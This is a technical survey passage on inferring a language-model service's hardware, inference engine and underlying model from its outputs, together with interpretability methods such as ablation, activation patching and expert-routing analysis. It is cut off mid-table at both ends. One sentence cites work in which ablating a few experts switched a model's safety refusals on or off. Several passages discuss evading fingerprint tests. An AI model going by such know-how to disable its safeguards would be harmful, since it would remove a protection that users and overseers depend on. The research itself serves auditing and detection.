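| Yes or no | 5,000 | Answer a factual question in one word | Prefill | 1 if it starts with "yes", otherwise 0 |
| Long context | 150 | Find a number in a long text | Prefill in chunks | 1 if it contains the number, otherwise 0 |
| Repetition | 100 | Repeat a sentence or word 100 times | Reusing the cache | Share of the repetitions completed |

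The scores from one system form a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Wimbauer and colleagues trained three classifiers on these lists, one each for the engine, the backend and the GPU. Each classifier is a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote on the answer.

### Perfect accuracy at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the classifiers identified every component correctly for all three models with as few as 113 prompts. About 10 prompts were enough to identify the engine reliably, while identifying the backend and the GPU took close to 100. The most useful prompts depended on the model, and Llama's smallest set consisted almost entirely of yes-or-no questions.

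This result shows that each of the 30 systems gave a different pattern of answers, but not that the classifiers learned, for example, what all H100s have in common. A system at temperature zero gives nearly the same answers every time, so a classifier only has to match them to a pattern from its training data. Wimbauer and colleagues describe this as a retrieval task. The investigator can collect those patterns only with a working copy of every candidate system.

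She also has to know which model the service runs, because a pattern that identifies vLLM with one model may be absent with another. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, compared vLLM with a reference implementation at temperature zero. Benchmark scores were almost identical for a Llama and a Gemma model, but differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures for a Qwen model.

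The investigator also needs the service's system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation. Accuracy was about 99.7% with three system prompts typical of real chatbots, but the test assumed that the attacker had already extracted them.

The batch size, which is the number of requests a GPU processes together, also affects rounding, and a customer can't control it. Wimbauer and colleagues trained classifiers on batches of 32, 64 and 128 and tested them on batches of 256. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was at least 94% for every component, so their description of the loss of accuracy as marginal is fair. For Qwen3-4B, however, accuracy fell to 77% for the backend and 68% for the GPU.

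### Withholding a component

Large AI companies may use engines or chips that outsiders can't obtain. To imitate this, Wimbauer and colleagues left all systems with a certain component out of training, then tested only on those systems. For example, they trained on the H100 and L4 systems and tested on the A100 systems.

The GPU classifier can't get this test right because it hasn't learned "A100" as a possible answer. The test can only measure whether the other components are still recognisable, such as whether the engine classifier identifies vLLM on an A100 after seeing it only on other GPUs. Engine identification held up best. This is better evidence than the perfect scores that an engine leaves its own trace, because the classifier no longer had a stored pattern for the whole system.

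But the test doesn't show that anyone can identify a proprietary component, or even notice that a component is unfamiliar. Wimbauer and colleagues accept that fingerprinting may be impossible for systems like those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because outsiders can't build reference copies.

### Higher temperatures

Above temperature zero, random choices of tokens obscure the effect of rounding. Wimbauer and colleagues therefore collected 50 answers to each prompt and combined the predictions by majority vote, which would take 5,650 queries with 113 prompts. Accuracy levelled off at around 10 to 20 answers per prompt. The averages across the three models, in percent, were:

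| Component | Always guessing the commonest option | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engine | 30 | 100 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Attention backend | 30 | 100 | 71 | 58 | 46 |
| GPU | 33 | 100 | 78 | 59 | 58 |

Only the engine's fingerprint remains fairly reliable at temperature 0.9, though its accuracy depends on the model and was 88% for Qwen2.5-7B but 57% for Llama.

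The 46% score for the backend is weak evidence that the backend leaves a trace separate from the engine's at this temperature. Three of the six backends work with only one of the four engines, so identifying the engine narrows down the backend. A classifier that always identified the engine correctly, and always guessed the same backend for each engine, would score 40%.

All these figures are for classifiers trained at the same temperature the service used. When the temperatures differed, average accuracy was between 30% and 49%, which is little better than guessing for the backend and GPU. An investigator can estimate the service's temperature by sending the same prompt repeatedly and seeing how much the answers vary, or she can try the provider's default.

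### Rounding and default settings

Engines have different default settings, which may contribute to their fingerprints along with rounding. Pape and colleagues ran the same models on five engines and a reference implementation, all at temperature zero on the same type of GPU. One model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, scored 78.5% on a set of maths problems with the reference implementation but 61.9% with the Ollama engine.

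Much of this gap came from two of Ollama's defaults, which added an extra token to the start of each prompt and penalised the model for repeating tokens. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.35 percentage points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.67. LMDeploy, one of the engines that Wimbauer and colleagues tested, also added a start token for this model.

Prefix caching, which reuses stored results when a new prompt starts the same way as an earlier one, is another possible cause. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Verma turned it on and off in a single engine, vLLM, and found that using it changed the text of 30% to 52% of answers, depending on the model. A classifier might therefore distinguish two engines by how they handle the cache. Such a fingerprint can identify an engine as long as providers keep its default settings, but a provider could remove it by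 changing a setting, and another engine with the same setting might leave the same trace.

A change in the date can also be mistaken for a hardware difference. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's default prompt includes the current date, and that tests spread over two days could show differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts when there should have been none. Wimbauer and colleagues used a Llama 3.2 model with its default prompt and don't mention fixing the date. If they tested different systems on different days, the Llama classifiers may have learned to detect the date instead of the component. The date can't explain the perfect scores for the two Qwen models, whose prompts don't include it.

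### Using log-probabilities

Log-probabilities reveal much more about a system than text does, because they can change even when the model chooses the same token. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) asked models for lists of random words and recorded the log-probabilities of the 256 likeliest tokens at each step. They split each number into the three parts a computer stores, its sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a classifier on them.

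When the model was known, the classifier distinguished 18 combinations of GPU, number format and attention code with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing, using 256 requests per combination. It identified every system using the BF16 format correctly and made errors only among those using FP16. When Zhang and colleagues served a model with SGLang on cloud GPUs, as a real provider might, accuracy was 99.1% across 16 combinations. In another test, the method distinguished chips from Nvidia, AMD and Amazon with 96.4% accuracy.

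Zhang and colleagues also tested the classifier on language models it hadn't seen in training, and accuracy fell to between 22.7% and 60.3%, against 25% for guessing. This was also an easier task, since the classifier only had to distinguish four number formats and didn't have to identify the GPU.

Some systems can't be told apart because they round in the same way. In tests with image classifiers, one method couldn't distinguish two similar Nvidia GPUs, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. Another, which adjusts an image until its label depends on the system, couldn't distinguish versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs.

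Fingerprinting from text is less informative, but it works on the many commercial services that no longer return log-probabilities.

### What a serving component contributes

Swapping one serving component while keeping the weights and prompt the same can show whether that component affected the output, as well as whether it was present. In the World Cup example, the last two rows of the table differ only in the engine, so the engine or its settings must have shifted the probabilities.

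Verma made a similar comparison by running Qwen3-8B on 256 maths problems and switching only the attention backend, from FlashAttention to FlashInfer. The text changed for 52% of the problems, compared with 0.86% when the backend stayed the same, so the switch accounts for nearly all of the changes. For the other 48% of problems, both backends produced identical text.

The backend also affects wording more than ability. With a higher limit on answer length, the two backends produced different text for 55.1% of problems, but accuracy was 90.2% with one and 92.6% with the other. That gap is about six problems, too few to show that either backend is better.

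Establishing a component's contribution is harder in a live service, where an outsider can't hold everything else fixed. Prompts that lead to near-ties are easy to find. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sent random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and kept those that produced more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services they tested.

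If the answers to these prompts later change, the provider may have replaced the GPU or the engine, but it may also have fine-tuned the model or edited the system prompt. To attribute the change to a serving component, the investigator would need to know that the model and system prompt had stayed the same.

### Mitigations and their cost

A provider can reduce rounding differences by calculating more precisely. Yuan and colleagues ran one model on a maths benchmark under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For over 90% of the problems, the model's output differed between at least two combinations. Using 32-bit arithmetic reduced this share to 2.2% but roughly doubled memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic and keeps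 the share below 3.4%.

LayerCast would probably make it much harder to identify a GPU from text, but not from log-probabilities. When Cooper and colleagues ran it on three types of GPU, the text differed for at most 0.51% of problems, but the gap between the top two logits was identical at no more than 4% of positions. Their own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of additions in most of the model's matrix multiplications. This made the gap identical on an A100 and an L40S at 98.4% of positions. It was identical on the H100 at only 9.6%, because ReproFuse doesn't control the attention calculation.

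ReproFuse is 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But it avoids the GPU's specialised matrix units, so a typical matrix multiplication during text generation takes about 2.4 times as long as on those units. Pape and colleagues consider it impractical to remove all numerical differences between engines, because fast services depend on the optimisations that cause them.

A provider can also hide the differences with noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping random bits in the logits, which takes little computation. However, noise strong enough to hide a fingerprint in text also changes some answers that would otherwise stay the same. Wimbauer and colleagues think this is acceptable for most everyday uses but perhaps not for medical decisions. They consider limiting the number and length of prompts the easiest defence, although an attacker can get around the limits by using several accounts.

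## Measurements inside the network that test a component's contribution

Verma swapped a model's attention backend, kept everything else the same, and showed that the backend contributed to the model's answers. An investigator with white-box access can similarly test a part of the model itself by changing what it computes during a run and seeing how the output changes.

Researchers developed most of these methods on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer has a hidden vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Every head and MLP takes the hidden vector as input and adds its output to it. The heads and MLPs are the components researchers usually test.

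### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest test is ablation. The investigator replaces a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and runs the same prompt again. If the answer's logit changes, the head probably contributed to it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ablation doesn't really remove a component, as Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Later layers still receive a replacement, which may be unlike anything they received in training. This unfamiliar input may change the answer even if the head's information didn't matter.

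Ablating random components gives a baseline for judging the effect of ablating chosen ones. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested whether a model could work out which conclusion more reports support. Ablating eight chosen heads lowered average accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random sets of eight heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. They had chosen the eight heads using only artificial yes-or-no prompts, not this task. These results are good evidence that the eight heads contribute as a group, although they don't show what each one does.

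Activation patching is more precise, because it replaces a component's activity with its activity from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of finding which components recall that the Colosseum is in Rome:

1. Run the prompt "The Louvre is in" and save the activity of every component.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in", but replace one component's activity with the saved version.
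3. Measure how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for the other components.

A patching result applies only to the difference between the two prompts. Here, both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the test does not detect components that only recognise English or a question of location. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would find the components that track the language.

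The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying activity from the altered prompt into the original run, called noising, tests whether a component is necessary for the answer. Copying activity from the original prompt into the altered run, called denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects both words raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Denoising the head doesn't restore it, because the altered prompt still lacks the word "Peace". Denoising the neuron does, but only because its saved activity already reflects the head's copying of "Nobel". A component that can restore an answer may therefore be just the last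 step in a longer process.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

Because each component adds its output to the hidden vector, an investigator can also split a logit into a sum without changing anything. If the components' outputs are c₁ to cₙ, counting the token's initial vector as one of them, and w is the answer token's row in the final matrix W, then, ignoring normalisation,

logit = w · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) = w · c₁ + w · c₂ + … + w · cₙ

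Each term is one component's direct contribution. This split by component is the same in every equivalent description of the model, unlike a split among the numbers in the hidden vector, but it requires access to the components' outputs.

Normalisation complicates the sum. Suppose the final normalisation layer scales the hidden vector to length 1, component P adds (3, 0) and component Q adds (0, 4). The total is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the layer scales it to (0.6, 0.8). A token whose logit equals the first number then has a logit of 0.6. The usual method treats the scaling as fixed, so it gives P a score of 0.6 and Q a score of zero. But without Q the vector would be (3, 0), which scales to (1, 0), and the logit would be 1. Q therefore lowers the logit by 0.4 despite its score of zero.

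Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each attention head's output from the final hidden vector, normalised again, and compared the change in the logit with the head's score from the usual split. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. They then replaced the normalisation layers with fixed scaling, fine-tuning the model as they went, and the error fell to zero. The resulting model's predictions are only slightly worse, but it is a different model, and they advise caution in using it to study the original. *IG-Lens* (2026) instead keeps the normalisation and includes its effect in the calculation, so the layers' contributions add up exactly to the change in the answer's probability.

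Even an exact split includes only what a component adds directly to the final hidden vector. The head in the Nobel example could score zero because it affects the answer only through the neuron, although patching would show that the answer depends on the head.

### Redundant components

Suppose the output is the larger of two parts, A and B, and both equal 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both gives 0. Someone who tested one part at a time would conclude that neither contributed.

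Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result, average a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose there are two parts, A and B, and either one alone is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. Adding A first raises the output by 1, while adding it after B changes nothing, so A's Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = ½, and B's is the same.

Splitting the credit equally seems fair, but it hides how the parts work together. With A and B still equal to 1, two very different rules give the same Shapley values:

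| Output | Drop from removing A alone | Gain from adding A alone | Shapley value of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger of A and B | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Smaller of A and B | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Average of A and B | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The right measure depends on the question. The drop from removing A shows whether the output needed A, and the gain from adding A shows whether A would have been enough without B. The Shapley value divides the credit between them. In the first row, the output didn't need A, but A was sufficient and receives half the credit. A claim that A "contributed" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the comparison.

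Real networks have this kind of redundancy. When GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", heads known as name movers copy "Mary" into the answer. If these heads are ablated, backup heads do part of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another model in which the remaining components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. In that case, an ablation shows only about 30% of the original component's effect.

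Single ablations are even worse at finding the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads in GPT-2 Small, including eight known backups. Ranking them by the effect of ablating each head in the intact model gave an AUROC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main name movers were removed gave an AUROC of 0.94.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for redundancy by comparing noising with denoising. As the first two rows of the table suggest, noising misses parts that can replace each other, and denoising misses parts that work only together. In GPT-2 Small, the connections that could replace each other came almost entirely from components with the same function, while those that worked only together usually came from components with different functions.

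*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of the heads involved in compensation already oppose the main heads in the intact model. If so, ablating a main head would also change the strength of that opposition, which can look like repair even when no spare part has switched on.

### Interactions that single patches miss

Testing components one at a time can also miss interactions between components that aren't redundant. Suppose that A feeds into B, that B normally copies A's value, and that both equal 1. An investigator has two theories: the output is B, or it is B + (A − 1)(B − A). They make the same predictions for every single patch:

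| Test | A | B | First theory | Second theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 and let B respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last test, which controls both components, separates them. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied the general problem for theories in which the output is a polynomial of degree at most three in the components' values and each component depends linearly on earlier ones. Single patches can't detect 30% of the dimensions of this set of theories when there are two components, or 71% when there are five.

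In real models, patching a single component revealed at least some difference between the rival theories in all 185 runs the researchers analysed, which came from GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models. But for the interaction the researchers predicted from each connection, the mean-square difference between the theories was more than ten times as large in 171 of those runs when they patched both components.

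Kadu and colleagues then tested whether a name mover's measured effect held after they changed an earlier head that influences it. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so the single-component measurement was a good guide in this case, although they describe the result as exploratory.

### Scoring many components at once

Testing every combination of components is impossible in practice, because a complete causal account of n components would take 2ⁿ runs (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, *Matryoshka attribution*, 2026). GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so the heads alone would take about 2 × 10⁴³ runs.

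Shah and colleagues introduced a practical alternative in 2024, called COAR. It ablates a random set of components, records the output for one example, and repeats this many times. It then uses linear regression to fit a score wᵢ for each component:

output ≈ b + Σ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if component i is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The score estimates how much the component adds to the output, averaged over many combinations of other missing components.

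In their largest test on a convolutional network, Shah and colleagues divided an image classifier into 22,720 filters and scored each filter's contribution by ablating 100,000 random subsets, each containing 5% of the filters. Predictions from these scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs under new random ablations, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating one filter at a time. Ablating eight filters chosen using the scores reduced the classifier's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy.

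A COAR score still depends on what fraction of the network's components the investigator ablates in each run. In the example where the output is the larger of A and B, A affects the output only when B is ablated. If A and B belong to a large network and she ablates 10% of its components in each run, B is ablated in about 10% of runs, so A's score is about 0.1. If she ablates half of the components, A's score is about 0.5.

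An additive score also can't represent an interaction. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* and propose a model that includes interactions. However, they fit it by making small changes to the network's inputs, so it can show which inputs interact but doesn't test the network's components.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) give each attention head a gate that multiplies its output by a number between 0 and 1. They fit all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on a task, once with a slight pressure to keep the gates open and once with a slight pressure to close them. If a head helps with the task, its gate stays open both times, and if it interferes, its gate stays closed both times. If a head is irrelevant, its gate is open in the first fit and closed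 in the second.

They repeated this with ten random seeds for each task on four Llama 3 models. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one of the ten fits, but far fewer did so in all ten. The share that helped in all ten was at most 1.5% on syntax questions and between 18% and 38% on maths questions, depending on the model. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several different sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task. Whether a particular head is necessary therefore depends on which others remain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) extends the method to MLPs and uses it to study whether a model answers a question or declines.

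Arora and colleagues instead learn a ranking of components. At each training step they pick a random number k, mostly preserve the activity of the k highest-ranked components, and push the others towards their activity on a different prompt. They then adjust the ranking so that the network keeps its original answer. The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The ranking is useful for finding a small set of components that is enough to produce the output, but a redundant component can still rank low because adding it doesn't improve the output when its counterpart is already in the set.

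Some methods that require less computation also miss certain components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) estimates contributions without patching each component and checks its rankings against exact patching on 1,024 heads of a Llama model. The method misses heads that suppress an answer, because it traces only what supports the answer's logit.

### Fingerprinting experts by their routing

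In a mixture of experts, an investigator can record which experts processed each token. *MoEXViz* (2026), a visualisation tool, adds code to each router to log the chosen experts, the weights on their outputs and the router's scores for all the experts. The log shows that an expert ran, but not that it changed the answer, since its output may have been too small to affect the choice of token. Testing whether it did requires an ablation or a patch.

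In *RouteMark*, He, Shen and colleagues (2025) used routing scores to detect whether someone had reused an expert without permission. They fine-tuned copies of the image model CLIP on five image datasets, including cars, satellite images and house numbers, and merged the copies into one model. Each expert is the set of weight changes from one copy. A router sets how strongly to apply each expert, whereas an ordinary mixture of experts runs only a few at a time.

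They define two fingerprints for each expert. The routing score fingerprint is a table with a row for each task i and a column for each layer l:

Sⱼ(i, l) = average score of expert j − average score of all experts

Both averages are for images from task i at layer l. The routing preference fingerprint adds up each row to get a total Tⱼ(i), then turns the totals into shares that sum to 1:

Pⱼ(i) = exp(Tⱼ(i)) / Σₖ exp(Tⱼ(k))

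For example, if there were only two tasks and an expert had totals of 2 for cars and 0 for house numbers, its shares would be 0.88 and 0.12.

To compare two experts, He and colleagues average the similarity of their routing scores and the similarity of their preferences, with 1 meant to indicate a perfect match. (The printed formula for the first similarity gives 0 for identical experts, which contradicts their results and is probably a sign error.)

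After one of the five experts was replaced with one trained on traffic signs, the remaining four had an average similarity of 0.941 to their originals. The new expert had no clear match, as its highest similarity was only 0.058 above its second highest, compared with a gap of more than 0.6 for most reused experts. Average similarity was also above 0.9 after fine-tuning, after pruning half of the weights, and after adding or deleting experts.

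In the reordering test, they shuffled the parameters inside the experts in a way that left every calculation unchanged. The routing fingerprint's similarity stayed at exactly 1, as it had to, because the shuffle doesn't affect the routing scores. Similarity fell to almost 0 under two methods that compare the experts' weights. They didn't report a test that changed the order of the experts themselves, but doing so should make little difference, since the method compares each suspected expert with every original.

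RouteMark's main practical limit is that it needs the router's internal scores, which an outsider can't see. It also needs test images from the tasks the original experts learned.

Another weakness of the experiments is that every expert was trained on a different task. A car expert trained independently might get much the same routing scores as the original. He and colleagues didn't test this, so their fingerprint may identify an expert's task without showing where the expert came from.

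### How specialised experts are

The experts in RouteMark specialise because each one began as a separate model for one task. In most language models, the experts and router are trained together, and the experts specialise much less clearly. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) studied two such models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, using sparse autoencoders. These translate a network's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea.

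Researchers took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then grouped the features of all the experts into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all its features in one cluster. In the deepest layer tested, an expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Choosing clusters at random would give about 16.6, so an expert's features are somewhat related but cover many subjects. For example, one expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

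A text's topic is therefore weak evidence of which expert ran. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge studies in which experts did look specialised, including one where ablating a small set of experts reliably switched a model's safety refusals on or off. The ablation result is evidence that those experts contribute to refusals, but it doesn't show that they do nothing else or that they ran whenever the model refused.

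Training also affects how specialised the experts are. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports that ordinary training spread each task across many experts. Adding a loss function that rewards task-specific routing sent each task mostly to one expert but left accuracy about the same. An outsider therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy how it divides work among its experts. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) measures this division from inside by training small models on clearly separate subjects and comparing their routing with that of a reference router that assigns experts by subject.

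Even perfect predictions of a model's outputs may not reveal what each expert computes. For example, if two experts always run together with equal weight, outputs of 1 and 3 give the same average as outputs of 2 and 2. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) studies when an accurate mixture model also recovers its individual experts. Fully recovering an expert requires enough data from all the inputs it handles and a consistent way to match the estimated experts to the true ones.

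### Checking guesses made from outputs

No one seems to have published a study in which researchers used only an unknown system's output to guess which components shaped it, then checked the guess against ablations or routing logs. Swapping decoders in an image generator tests the decoder's contribution directly, but the experimenters already know which decoder they are using.

The closest test for experts is probably in RouterInterp. Lasy and colleagues had one language model write a description of when each expert runs, based on the internal features and examples of the router's choices. A second model read the description and new passages, and predicted whether the expert had run on the highlighted words. The researchers then compared its predictions with the router's actual choices.

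The average F1 score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for always predicting that the expert ran. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, 47% of the positive predictions were correct, although the expert had run in only 15% of the passages. The text therefore provided information about the routing, but slightly more than half of the positive predictions were wrong.

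An outsider would face a harder problem. Writing the descriptions required access to the inside of the model, and the test used passages from an existing collection of text rather than the model's own answers. The highlighting also made the test easier, because in passages where the expert had run, it marked the words that the router had sent to that expert.

A proper test could use an open mixture-of-experts model. One team would see only the model's answers and predict which experts contributed to each. A second team would check the routing log to see whether those experts ran, then ablate them to see whether the answer changed. The second team would need to ablate experts both singly and in combination, since a correct prediction could otherwise look wrong if the expert was redundant. Ablating random sets of experts from the same layers, matched for how often they run, would show how much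 any ablation of that size changes the answer.

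## Identifying language models from their answers, in tests and in deployed services

Outsiders can try to identify the largest component of a commercial service, the language model itself, even though they can't ablate its experts or read its routing log. Many customers buy access to models through resellers or platforms such as OpenRouter, and a reseller can cut its costs by secretly answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

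Investigators identify language models mainly from their one-word answers to trivial questions, their replies to a few specially chosen prompts, and the style of their ordinary prose.

LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) sends a model eight chosen queries and passes the replies to a trained classifier. Parikh (2026) reports in *Forty Questions* that LLMmap identifies 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. Bruckner (2026) objects in *One Token Is Enough* that such queries are so distinctive that a dishonest provider could recognise them and send them to the genuine model.

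### Random numbers and favourite colours

Bruckner used simpler questions, asking models to flip a coin, name a favourite number or colour, or pick a random letter, word, colour, animal, city or number (from 1 to 10, or from 1 to 100). These ten tasks, each written in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, gave 40 combinations. Bruckner ran each one on 165 models through OpenRouter, usually 30 times at temperature 1, and collected about 326,000 answers for $34.44.

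Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. When Bruckner asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers. It depends on entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a distribution P is:

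H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p

The divergence is the entropy of the two distributions' average, minus the average of their entropies:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

Suppose model A always answers "heads" to the coin question, and model B answers "heads" half of the time. A's entropy is 0 bits and B's is 1 bit, so the average of their entropies is 0.5 bits. Their average distribution is 75% heads, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for two models that never give the same answer.

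Bruckner's distance between two models is the average divergence over the 40 combinations. The median distance was 0.463 between different models and 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers. The second figure is above zero because small samples differ by chance.

An investigator can check a service's claim about its model by collecting answers from a trusted copy of that model and accepting the claim if the distance between the two sets of answers is below a threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of honest services rejected equals the share of substitutes accepted. Bruckner's equal error rate was 7.3%, which corresponds to wrongly rejecting about 12 of the 165 comparisons of a model with itself and wrongly accepting nearly 2,000 of the 27,060 comparisons between different models. With only eight of the combinations, or about 120 questions,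 the rate was 10.6%.

If 5% of services used a substitute, a service that failed the test at this threshold would have only about a 40% chance of being one of them. That estimate is probably too high, because Bruckner's genuine comparisons used the same mix of hosting companies on both sides, and the AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the reference came from a different host. Also, most of the other comparisons were between unrelated models, whereas a dishonest reseller might choose a smaller model from the same family.

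Bruckner also guessed that each model belonged to the same family as the other model with the nearest fingerprint. This was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. It worked for about 19 of the 21 GPT models but only 7 of the 12 Claude models.

### Forty everyday questions

Parikh asked 94 models 96 questions such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet", eight times each, and counted the answers. A new set of answers then gets a score for each candidate model:

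score = Σ log((n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V))

For each question, N is the number of reference answers from the candidate, n is how many of them match the new answer, and V is one more than the number of distinct answers from all the models. The 0.1 prevents one unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. The method predicts the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose N is 6 and V is 10 for "Name a smell". Model A answered "petrichor" five times and "lavender" once, while model B answered "lavender" six times. If the hidden model answers "petrichor", the fractions are 5.1/7 for A and 0.1/7 for B, which favours A by a factor of 51. The answer "lavender" favours B by a factor of only 5.5, so unusual answers are the most useful.

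With one answer to each of 40 questions, Parikh identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. Accuracy was 54.5% with ten questions and 98.4% with all 96. In a comparison on similar data, choosing the model with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence was only 65% accurate with 40 answers, because one answer per question is too few to estimate a distribution. Bruckner's figure for model families is lower because the task was harder, as the model being tested was missing from the reference set.

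Parikh then tested the fingerprint under different conditions. Fourteen models answered 31 of the questions twice on a later day, and Parikh identified them 98% of the time. Accuracy fell to 89% with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and to 86% with one instructing them to be a friendly assistant called Ava. Asking each question four times raised these figures to 94% and 91%.

In a blind test, Parikh queried ten of the models through another company, DeepInfra, under random code names, and recorded the guesses before looking at the key. All ten guesses were right with the full set of questions, and eight with the best 20. Because the sample was only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score runs from 69% to 100%. The test may have been slightly too easy, because DeepInfra is one of OpenRouter's hosts and could have supplied some of the reference answers.

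Parikh hasn't tested a way for the method to return "none of these", so it identifies an unfamiliar model as the known model whose answers are most similar.

### Style in ordinary prose

Passive fingerprinting has to rely on the writing alone. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, studied which features of prose identify a model. They collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from eight models, each from a different family, and trained classifiers on several kinds of features. They then removed clues step by step. The accuracies below are in percent, and guessing would score 12.5%:

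| Text | Length, layout and punctuation | Words and letter sequences | All features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 52.4 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Without the first and last words | 48.8 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| Also without formatting | 41.9 | 72.5 | 71.9 |
| Also without capitals and punctuation | 25.6 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 48.1 | 68.2 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrased, then stripped as above | 23.1 | 53.9 | 55.9 |

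Formatting is easy to remove, but much of the fingerprint is in word choice. Even after paraphrasing and the removal of formatting, accuracy was about halfway between chance and perfect. The paraphrasing model was told to keep every fact, the tone and the broad organisation of the text, so the remaining fingerprint probably includes the content of each model's answers as well as their style.

Accuracy also depends on the prompt. On prompts from a new source, the classifier was 95.3% accurate for arguments and advice, 87.8% for creative writing, 39.4% for texts that combined given notes, and 35.9% for rewrites of a given passage. The last two scores were low because those tasks leave a model few choices. Modarres and colleagues got better results on both by representing each answer as a list of numbers and subtracting the average for all eight models' answers to the same prompt. This removes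 what the answers have in common, but it requires an answer from every candidate model.

Closely related models were often harder to separate, but not always. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy with all the features was between 61.4% and 72.1%, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was also low for Qwen3 8B and 14B, at 62.3%, but it was 94.4% for two versions of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters.

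For the closest comparison, Modarres and colleagues trained LoRA updates on maths problems for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They added each update to the original weights at seven strengths, from 5% to 100%. Stronger updates were easier to tell from the original model, but neighbouring strengths were hard to tell apart. The averages for classifiers that used words and letter sequences were:

| Comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
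| --- | --- | --- |
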